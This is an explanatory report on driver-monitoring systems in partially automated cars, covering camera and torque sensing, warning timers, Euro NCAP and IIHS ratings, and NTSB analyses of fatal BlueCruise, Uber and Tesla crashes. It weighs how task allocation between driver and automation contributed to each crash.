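| Torque sensor in the steering | Force that turns the wheel | A hand resting on the wheel; where the driver is looking |
| Touch sensor in the rim | Contact between a hand and the wheel | Whether the hand is steering; where the driver is looking |
| Camera facing the driver | Direction of the head and eyes; closed eyes | Whether the driver has understood what is ahead |

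A torque sensor can wrongly flag an attentive driver or pass a distracted one. On a straight road, an attentive driver may hold the wheel without turning it, which produces the same reading as letting go. A driver who is reading a message can pass the check by nudging the wheel with a knee. A touch sensor detects a resting hand, but the driver can still be reading.

Cameras provide more direct evidence if they track both the head and the eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. Software that tracks only the head can't detect that a driver facing forward is looking down at a screen. Very dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe can also hide the eyes. The protocol allows monitoring to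 fail for these reasons, but the car must tell the driver within ten seconds that it has stopped working.

Even perfect eye tracking would not show whether a driver understands the situation. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, and they would have passed any gaze test.

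### From the first warning to the lockout

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera on top of the steering column. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It works like this:

1. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as watching the road.
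2. If the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, the car issues a warning. Drivers who are looking at the instrument panel get a message there, and a chime three seconds later if they don't look up. All others get the message and the chime together.
3. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
4. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop.

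Tesla's Autopilot could also lock drivers out. In the 2020 Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the reminders began with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. One tone followed, then two, then a continuous tone, while the car slowed and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

Designers start with a silent message because a sudden alarm could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. But a silent message does little to alert someone who is looking elsewhere. In the sequences that escalated further, the silent message lasted 13 seconds on average, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 400 metres. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, though nobody has yet confirmed this.

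### Looking away without a warning

The rule for resetting the warning timer matters as much as the timer's length. Suppose the car issues a warning after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and any glance back resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.5 is looking away 90% of the time and never gets a warning.

Euro NCAP also treats drivers as distracted once they have looked away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The same driver has looked away for 4.5 seconds after the first cycle and 9 after the second. The total reaches ten seconds one second into the third cycle, so the warning sounds after eleven seconds.

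That rule's count also resets, according to NTSB, once the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A two-second glance is much more useful than a half-second one, but a driver can still learn to exploit the reset. The table compares three repeated patterns.

| Repeated pattern | Time looking away | Five seconds in a row | Ten seconds in thirty, cleared by a two-second look | Ten seconds in thirty, never cleared |
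|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away 4.5 seconds, back 0.5 | 90% | No warning | Warning after 11 seconds | Warning after 11 seconds |
| Away 2.9 seconds three times, with two half-second looks in between, then back for 2 | 74% | No warning | No warning | Warning after 13 seconds |
| Mirror check of 1 second, back for 2 | 33% | No warning | No warning | Warning after 28 seconds |

Without a reset, the rule would detect the driver in the second row, but it would also interrupt someone carefully checking the mirrors before a lane change. Software can reduce such false alarms by treating a glance at a mirror differently from a glance at a phone.

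Euro NCAP makes this distinction by letting carmakers earn points for warning about glances at the central screen or the footwell, but not at mirrors or instruments. For both kinds of glance, carmakers can earn points by making emergency braking more sensitive, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 0.2 seconds. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the driver responding.

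### The NTSB's examination of Ford's camera

The NTSB examined Ford's system after two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary cars. In San Antonio, the system recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

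Each of the driver's glances at the road reset Ford's timer, which restarted whenever he looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. None of his looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the limit for a single glance in NHTSA's guidelines, so shortening the timer to two seconds would not have helped either. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, more than Euro NCAP's limit of ten.

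A warning about accumulated glances might still not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before it and looked away again after each one. A system that ignores earlier lapses cannot respond more strongly to a driver who looks up at each chime and then returns to the screen. A lockout after repeated lapses would at least have ended hands-free driving, although the driver could have kept using the screen while steering.

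In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, which the investigators judged to be at the top of the steering wheel and probably a phone. In November 2024 they tested whether the system could distinguish looking at a phone in that position from looking at the road. They sat a volunteer in a stationary Mach-E, matched his posture to the driver's as closely as they could, and watched how the software classified his gaze.

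When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the software classified his gaze as on the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, upright or sideways, the software classified his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and can't record what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so a driver could read messages there indefinitely without getting a warning.

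The test involved one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, and one parked car. It shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often it happens on the road or whether it happened in Philadelphia. A better algorithm might not solve the problem if the phone is outside the camera's view. The designer may need a second camera, mounted higher, that also covers the driver's hands.

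The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight. It also credited Ford with improving on systems that rely on steering torque alone.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through torque on the wheel and use of certain controls.

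| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the silent message | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Alerts that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

The drivers learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but they also triggered more alerts. By the fourth week, a silent message appeared about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 mph. In the periods around these messages, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in the first week. They also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. Once an alert had ended, they let go of the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

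Drivers using Autopilot learned that nudging the steering wheel was enough to count as paying attention. IIHS president David Harkey blames the way the system defines attention. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he warns against teaching people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The torque sensor also produced many needless alerts. In about half of the cases where the recordings showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the silent message appeared. The messages could also distract drivers from the road. Drivers looked at the road or the mirrors 77% of the time before an alert, but only 56% of the time while the message was on the central screen, mainly because they looked at the screen.

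Lockouts are harder to assess because there were only 16, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. They fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues see lockouts as an effective deterrent for people who persistently misuse the system. That is plausible, but data from four drivers are weak evidence, and growing familiarity with the car could explain some of the decline.

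The study had no group that drove without reminders, so it can't show how inattentive these drivers would have been without them. The researchers also examined behaviour only around the alerts, not over whole trips. Many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones, but if drivers' glances back at the road are as brief as those in San Antonio, they may notice nothing.

A second field study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), followed 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. According to IIHS, they were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use a phone with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than without it. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist increased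 in the second half of the month. The third group, which had improved lane centring and updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

The study supports the finding that drivers are more distracted with partial automation than without it, but it is only weak evidence that each improvement in the automation makes them more distracted. The NTSB drew the stronger conclusion, writing that later systems with longer continuous steering led to considerably more distraction. Reagan was more cautious and said the team couldn't be sure that the software caused the differences. After the second group, the team had recruited only people who drove a lot on motorways, and such people may be more inclined to do other things at the wheel.

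### Rules and ratings

Carmakers face different demands in different markets, and some of the most detailed ones come from organisations that have no legal power.

| Rule or rating | Force | What it requires or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Binding in countries that apply it, including the EU | Level 2 systems that monitor the driver's engagement and escalate their warnings |
| EU rule on distraction warnings | Binding for all new vehicles since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring and warnings, with or without automation |
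| Euro NCAP | Voluntary rating | Detection of long looks away, accumulated short ones, phone use and sleep |
| IIHS | Voluntary rating | Accurate head and eye tracking, detection of handheld objects, resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
| US federal standard | None | No performance requirements for driver monitoring |

UN Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024, calls Level 2 systems "driver control assistance systems". Manufacturers need approval before selling such a system in the EU, but in the United States they certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which cover driver monitoring.

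Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately from its star rating. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points each for vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup, and combines them like this:

total = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement + safety backup

Suppose a system scores 90 for assistance, 50 for engagement and 75 for backup. Its total is 125 (50 + 75), which earns the grade "moderate". If engineers raise assistance to 100, the total stays at 125. If they raise engagement to 70 instead, the total rises to 145, which is "good". Strong assistance therefore can't offset weak engagement. Of the schemes compared here, this one comes closest to reflecting the central problem of partial automation in its score.

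Strong backup, however, can compensate for weak engagement. With 50 points for engagement and 90 for backup, the same car would also be "good". This is easier to defend, because emergency braking and a controlled stop for an unresponsive driver work without the driver's attention. The scheme is weaker on driver monitoring, which makes up only a quarter of the engagement score. The rest comes from consumer information, the status display and how well the steering cooperates with the driver, so a system with no monitoring could still score 75 for engagement. Euro NCAP partly makes up for this by giving no driver monitoring points in the star rating to a car that earns less than half of the points for either monitoring or steering cooperation.

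The protocol also gives four bonus points for a lockout after about three distractions within half an hour, but it caps the points for detecting distraction. Systems that measure only torque get no points for hands-on monitoring.

One questionable provision allows a carmaker to delay the warning for a long look away from 3 seconds to 4.5 when assistance is on, as long as the car uses the stricter timing in some demanding situations, such as complex traffic. At 130 km/h, a car travels 54 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Fewer warnings on an empty motorway will annoy drivers less, but drivers there have the least reason to look up on their own, and they can still come upon a stationary car.

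Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that the IIHS has rated safeguards since 2024, including monitoring, escalating alerts and what the car does if the driver fails to respond. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, has its own ratings, and the two have disagreed about some vehicles. The NTSB takes this as a sign that the industry needs an authoritative agreement on what makes a system safe.

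The NTSB can only recommend rules. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to require systems that meet them. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could develop the standards alone. It presented early research results that November. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its old recommendations with a more specific one, which asked NHTSA to require warnings about accumulated glances away from the road, detection of phones in the driver's line of sight, and alerts timed to keep each glance away short.

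### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla is seeking EU-wide approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and member states may vote on it in committee on 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12 of 27, three short of what Tesla needs (Prior, 2026, *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Germany's transport minister also favours a quick approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

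The objections concern more than the camera. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC protested that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits.

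Tesla has agreed with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to reduce the margin by which its driving software can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the software's maximum speed will fall from 75 to 55 km/h. Under firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops in 31 metres from the higher speed and 17 metres from the lower one, so a supervising driver has 14 more metres in which to notice that the car has overlooked a pedestrian.

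Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that, according to emails obtained by Reuters, Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review of FSD and objected to a bill of €365,000. The pressure alone doesn't establish that the review was inadequate, but it makes it more important for other countries to examine the evidence themselves, including how reliably the system detects drivers who have stopped watching.

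### Sleeping drivers in the United States

On 10 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the US transport secretary to act on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. His letter cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, in which people appear to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)). He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards perform when drivers cover the cabin camera or use sunglasses or hats to defeat it.

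The videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, since nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed, and some clips may be staged. But Euro NCAP's criteria suggest how a car could respond. Euro NCAP defines a microsleep as closing the eyes for one to two seconds and sleep as closing them for at least three, and it rewards an immediate warning in both cases. After six seconds, the car may treat the driver as unresponsive and begin a controlled stop. If the camera is completely blocked, the assistance must switch off within ten seconds for the system to earn any points for detecting distraction. A car that met all these criteria should not carry a sleeping driver far.

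NHTSA did not immediately comment on the letter, and a request from one member of Congress does not oblige it to act. It was already investigating Full Self-Driving over poor visibility and traffic violations, but neither investigation is mainly about sleeping drivers. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The later videos suggest those changes did not end the problem.

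The camera in Ford's 2022 Mach-E detects distraction but not drowsiness. A separate feature infers drowsiness from irregular steering, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand. When Ford's BlueCruise system takes over the steering, the car can no longer detect a tired driver.

### Names, displays, training and limits on use

A designer can also try to prevent drivers from expecting too much of the automation. Euro NCAP gives ten points to a system name that includes "assist" or a variation of it, five to a neutral name, and none to one that includes "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive". "Full Self-Driving" would earn no points, while "Tesla Assisted Driving", which ETSC reports is the new name, should earn all ten.

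Two-thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed in 2026 believed that advertising overstates what these systems can do, according to Claims Journal. The survey measured opinion, and the brake maker Brembo paid for it. An accurate name probably helps most when the driver is new to the car, before months without a failure make watching seem unnecessary.

Displays can prevent some mode errors. Euro NCAP rewards cars that have a status indicator always visible in the driver's line of sight, and a sound or vibration when the car reduces its assistance. A driver like Kyle Shanahan, who wrongly believed that the system was on, might notice a missing green symbol before reaching for a phone. Euro NCAP also tests whether the system switches off when something blocks one of its sensors. It allows the system two minutes to do so, during which a car at 110 km/h would travel almost four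 kilometres.

An automated system's limits are harder to display than its status. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford wanted to avoid needless braking for bridges and signs. The NTSB notes that the owner's manual does not specifically mention this. Even a driver who knew about this limit would have to remember it at the right moment, perhaps months after learning it.

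Training has the same weakness. Before the Tesla study began, participants had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, probably more than most buyers get. Even so, one of them was locked out 12 times. Training can help drivers who don't know the rules, but it does less for those who know them and find them tedious.

Limits built into a system apply whether or not drivers remember them or want to follow them. In hands-free mode, Ford's BlueCruise works only on motorways that the company has mapped and approved. The hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). Drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking in both modes. The NTSB wants Ford to keep the braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system.

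The car could also adjust its monitoring to the road. BlueCruise did not shorten its alert timer in the roadworks in Philadelphia, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower. At 110 km/h, a car travels 153 metres before the first warning with a five-second timer, and 61 metres with a two-second timer. The longer timer might be tolerable on a clear motorway but far too long beside a closed lane. Such adjustments matter more for door-to-door systems, because their makers want them to work on nearly every road and so can't keep drivers safe by restricting the systems to a map of approved motorways.

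## Tracing crashes back to how the tasks were divided

When a partly automated car crashes, investigators often find that the automation failed and the driver didn't correct it in time. To learn about the design, they also have to ask how the driver and the automation came to have those jobs. One way to do this is to list every function that could have prevented the crash and, for each, ask who was supposed to perform it, what that person or system did, and what change might have led to a different outcome.

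The answer to the first question depends on what the car can do as well as on the owner's manual. If the automation can't perform a function in the conditions of the crash, that function belongs to the driver, even if the driver doesn't know it.

The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 suit this method because the NTSB recovered data on speed, braking and where the drivers were looking. Both crashes happened at night in hands-free mode, and neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked or steered before impact.

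### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone and killed the Honda's driver.

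The driver of a Chevrolet, who was controlling her speed manually, had avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes to the right. She then saw the crash in her mirror, 5 to 15 seconds later by her own estimates. Because of that gap, the NTSB ruled out a "cut-out", in which a vehicle ahead swerves and suddenly reveals a stopped one.

The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of 396 metres. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the Mach-E needed 80 metres to stop, so its driver had more than nine seconds to start braking. In practice he had less, because a distant car at night looks much the same whether it is moving or not. The main clue is that a stopped car appears to grow faster as it gets closer. Drivers also don't expect a stopped car on a nearly empty motorway. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard. People who saw the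 scenes briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. The Mach-E driver's last three glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds or less.

| Function | Who had it | What happened | Change that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and holding the set speed | Car | It kept its lane at about 75 mph | None needed |
| Watching the road | Driver | He looked mostly at the navigation screen | Spoken directions; less to read on the screen |
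| Checking that the driver watches | Car | It warned him twice, then rated him attentive | Adding up short glances; a lockout |
| Slowing for a stopped vehicle | Driver, at this speed | He did not react | Cruise control that responds to stopped vehicles; a lower maximum speed |
| Emergency braking | Car, as a backup | It was on but never requested braking | Sensors that recognise a stopped car at night |

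The second warning came eight seconds before the crash, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. The driver probably looked up, since the car issued no further warnings, and he still had more than five seconds to start braking. The monitoring system seems to have got him to look back at the road without making him notice the Honda.

The fourth row of the table shows the clearest fault in the division. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking to work in such conditions either. Yet hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the car steers while only the driver can spot and respond to stopped vehicles. The Fitts list produced the same division in the motorway example.

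Ford could close this gap by limiting hands-free mode to 65 mph. That would annoy customers on a 70 mph motorway, and it might not have saved the Honda driver, because even at lower speeds the cruise control brakes only if the sensors identify the object as a hazard with high confidence.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through long-term roadworks on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing on the road, and the other was getting out of his car.

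The Mach-E driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, based on a hospital test more than three hours later. A second test found cannabis. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which the car's camera could not distinguish from looking at the road.

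A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E's sensors were apparently still tracking the Genesis 1.8 seconds before the crash, as it moved out of the way. This could have been a cut-out, but the Mach-E recorded only the last two seconds of sensor data, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes. The swerve would also have warned an attentive driver.

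| Function | Who had it | What happened | Change that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging fitness to drive | Driver | She drove while impaired | Alcohol detection in the car |
| Choosing the speed | Driver | She drove 27 mph over the limit | A speed limiter that stays on with BlueCruise |
| Judging whether the road suits hands-free driving | Car | It allowed hands-free driving in the roadworks | Hands on the wheel or faster warnings in roadworks |
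| Watching the road | Driver | She probably looked at a phone | Putting the phone out of reach |
| Checking that the driver watches | Car | It rated her attentive | A camera that can see the phone |
| Emergency braking | Car, as a backup | It was on but did not brake | A lower speed; better sensors |

The first function, deciding whether to drive, is badly assigned because it falls to a driver whose judgement is impaired by alcohol. Automation adds to the problem if it makes the trip seem manageable.

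Speed is the function Ford could most easily have reassigned. The Mach-E had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the limit, but drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph or use BlueCruise without it. The table shows how much time an attentive driver would have had before needing to brake at different speeds, assuming an unobstructed view of the Elantra from 160 metres and the same firm braking as before.

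| Speed | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|
| 72.4 mph, the actual speed | 2.6 seconds |
| 65 mph, the limit plus 20 mph | 3.4 seconds |
| 55 mph, the limit plus 10 mph | 4.7 seconds |
| 45 mph, the limit | 6.5 seconds |

Requiring the feature without reducing the 20 mph margin would therefore have gained less than a second. The driver probably had less time than the table shows, because the Genesis blocked her view for part of the approach.

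The NTSB inferred that the speed feature was off, because 72 mph exceeds the posted 45 mph limit by more than the 20 mph the feature allows. This assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed the signs, the feature could have been on and allowed up to 75 mph. The car keeps no record of whether the feature is on, so nobody can check.

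The driver had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds when she crashed, so a long, uneventful stretch of supervision on that trip can't explain her inattention. She may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips, but the NTSB could not find out how well she knew it. The agency inferred overreliance mainly from her apparent phone use and an earlier warning for looking away, which is weaker evidence than it had for alcohol and speed.

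### The limits of emergency braking

The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Switching it off removes a layer of protection, but that did not cause either crash, because the system was on in both cars. It turns on by default each time the car starts.

In Philadelphia, the car detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away. The system gave the detection a confidence rating of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking requires a 5. The radar had probably picked up the Elantra while the camera had not. Radar alone is poor evidence of a stopped car, since bridges and signs also reflect it. The system requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second before impact. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored such data recorded nothing about the crash.

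The Mach-E had done well in braking tests at the time. The tests with a stopped vehicle ahead only went up to 25 mph in the United States and 80 km/h (50 mph) at Euro NCAP, so they provided little evidence of how well the car would brake at more than 70 mph. A driver who had read the ratings could easily have expected more protection than the car offered.

From September 2029, a new American standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, day or night. Between 62 and 90 mph the car must brake, but the standard does not specify by how much. The NTSB worked out what this could mean for San Antonio. A car that can just stop from 62 mph has to start braking about 45 metres before the obstacle. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious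 or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

The benefit would be smaller if the car recognised the obstacle later at high speed, which the standard allows. The injury figures don't apply to someone standing on the road, as one of the Philadelphia victims was. But at 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have had to stop before reaching the Elantra.

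### Probable causes, recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB gives the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation. It lists two contributing factors: the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the position of the Honda, whose driver may have stopped there because he was drunk.

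The probable cause given for the Philadelphia crash is that the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, and possibly also by cannabis, and was distracted, probably by a phone. Her speed contributed, and so did Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed control with BlueCruise. Ford's design choices appear in only one of the two probable cause statements, and the weaknesses of the driver monitoring system appear in neither, although the report criticises them at length in its findings.

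The recommendations are all addressed to organisations that can change cars or rules. Besides the changes to driver monitoring, the NTSB asked for the following:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.
- NHTSA should require cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record what the automation was doing.
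- NHTSA should require new cars to detect alcohol impairment and limit driving. Congress had set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule on such technology, which NHTSA missed.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and should set speed margins that suit the road and the system's abilities.

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked all three organisations to reply within 90 days. The recommendations to Ford cover new vehicles, so Ford could accept them in full without changing the cars already on the road.

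Ford had defended the main design choice during the investigation, saying it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. It said that sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target at the long range needed at high speed, and that sudden needless braking endangers the traffic behind. This is a reasonable argument against making the brakes more sensitive, but it does not explain why the car should drive hands-free at speeds where Ford doesn't expect it to recognise a stopped vehicle.

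### A professional supervisor in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is evidence against relying on better training to solve the problem. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with a paid supervisor behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Once it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off while the test software was driving.

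These choices left the supervisor as the only safeguard in an emergency, and the car gave her no useful warning. She had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its supervisors and its lack of adequate measures against complacency.

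Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A second person could have watched the road or noticed the phone, and independent emergency braking would not have depended on anyone's attention. The crash shows that hiring someone to supervise the automation doesn't guarantee that they will, though it doesn't show that training is useless.

### A driver who overrode the automation

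Drivers can also cause a crash by taking over a function that the automation was performing. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) concerns a Tesla Model 3 that left a street in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

After a deadly Tesla crash, the driver told police that the car was driving itself. The NTSB's preliminary findings partly support this, because Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was engaged. But he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car hit a house at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Because a driver can control the speed while the system is engaged, knowing that it was engaged isn't enough to establish who was driving.

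Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) notes that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. The findings don't explain why the driver accelerated. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, pressed it on purpose or lost control of his body, and each possibility would call for a different remedy. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* puts the time needed for the final report at 12 to 24 months.

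The allocation question is how much authority the accelerator should have. Drivers need to override automation that hesitates in the middle of a junction, so the car can't simply disable the pedal. But hardly anyone needs to exceed 70 mph on a residential street. A car could make the pedal resist strongly once it is far above the speed limit, or cut the power when it detects a wall straight ahead. Both measures would help a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who meant to accelerate might push through the resistance but couldn't override the power cut.

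### A driver who thought the system was on

Kyle Shanahan's crash, which he described at a press conference in August 2026, is a simple example of a mode error. Full Self-Driving was off, which left the steering to him, so nobody was steering while he reached for his phone.

Because the system wasn't running, better automation would not have helped. It may even have made the driver's mistake more likely, since someone who has used a system for years without trouble has little reason to check whether it is on. A clear status display helps only drivers who look at it. A sound when the system switches off would help if the system had been on earlier in the trip, but not if the driver had forgotten to start it. The most reliable remedy would be a backup that also works in manual driving, such as a warning when the driver's head drops out of view, or steering that keeps the car from crossing into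 the oncoming lane.

The evidence in this case is much weaker than in the others. Carscoops relies on other outlets' reports of what Shanahan said, and his account doesn't establish why he thought the system was on or whether the car gave any warning.

### What crash reports can and cannot establish

A well-documented crash can prove that something is possible. The San Antonio crash proves that a sober driver who knows the system can look at a screen, glance up repeatedly, satisfy the monitoring software and still hit a car that had been in view for several seconds. This one crash is enough to justify fixing that software.

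But crash reports can't show how often drivers fail. Suppose the automation in each of two car models fails to detect 1,000 stopped vehicles. Drivers of the first model miss one of them, and drivers of the second miss 500. An investigator who examines one crash from each model may find a distracted driver and an undetected vehicle in both, even though drivers of the second model miss 500 times as often. Calculating those rates requires counting the drivers who braked in time, who usually leave no public record. The NTSB knows about the Chevrolet driver in San Antonio, for example, only because someone behind her crashed.

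Even fatal crashes can escape a manufacturer's notice for weeks. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

The last column of an allocation table also mixes arithmetic with predictions about behaviour. A lower speed would certainly have given the Philadelphia driver more time, but we can only guess whether a lockout would have made the San Antonio driver watch the road. Investigators who know how a crash ended can easily overrate a change that would have prevented it and overlook the harm it might do on other trips, such as by causing needless braking.

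### Misconduct or foreseeable misuse

Many people would say these tables overcomplicate something simple. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. She could have killed someone while driving a car with no automation. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver. The Mach-E's manual stated that owners were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times, and Shanahan took full responsibility for his crash. On this view, carmakers should not have to design around people who ignore clear instructions, and careful drivers should not have to put up with extra warnings and lockouts because of them.

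This argument is stronger for Philadelphia than for San Antonio. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication and had no earlier crashes or traffic violations. He was apparently looking at directions on Ford's built-in screen. In the last half-minute before the crash, the car warned him twice for looking away from the road for at least five seconds, but it let him continue hands-free. His last three looks at the screen were each shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines allow, and triggered no warning. He was clearly inattentive, but in a way many ordinary drivers would recognise, and the design did little to stop it.

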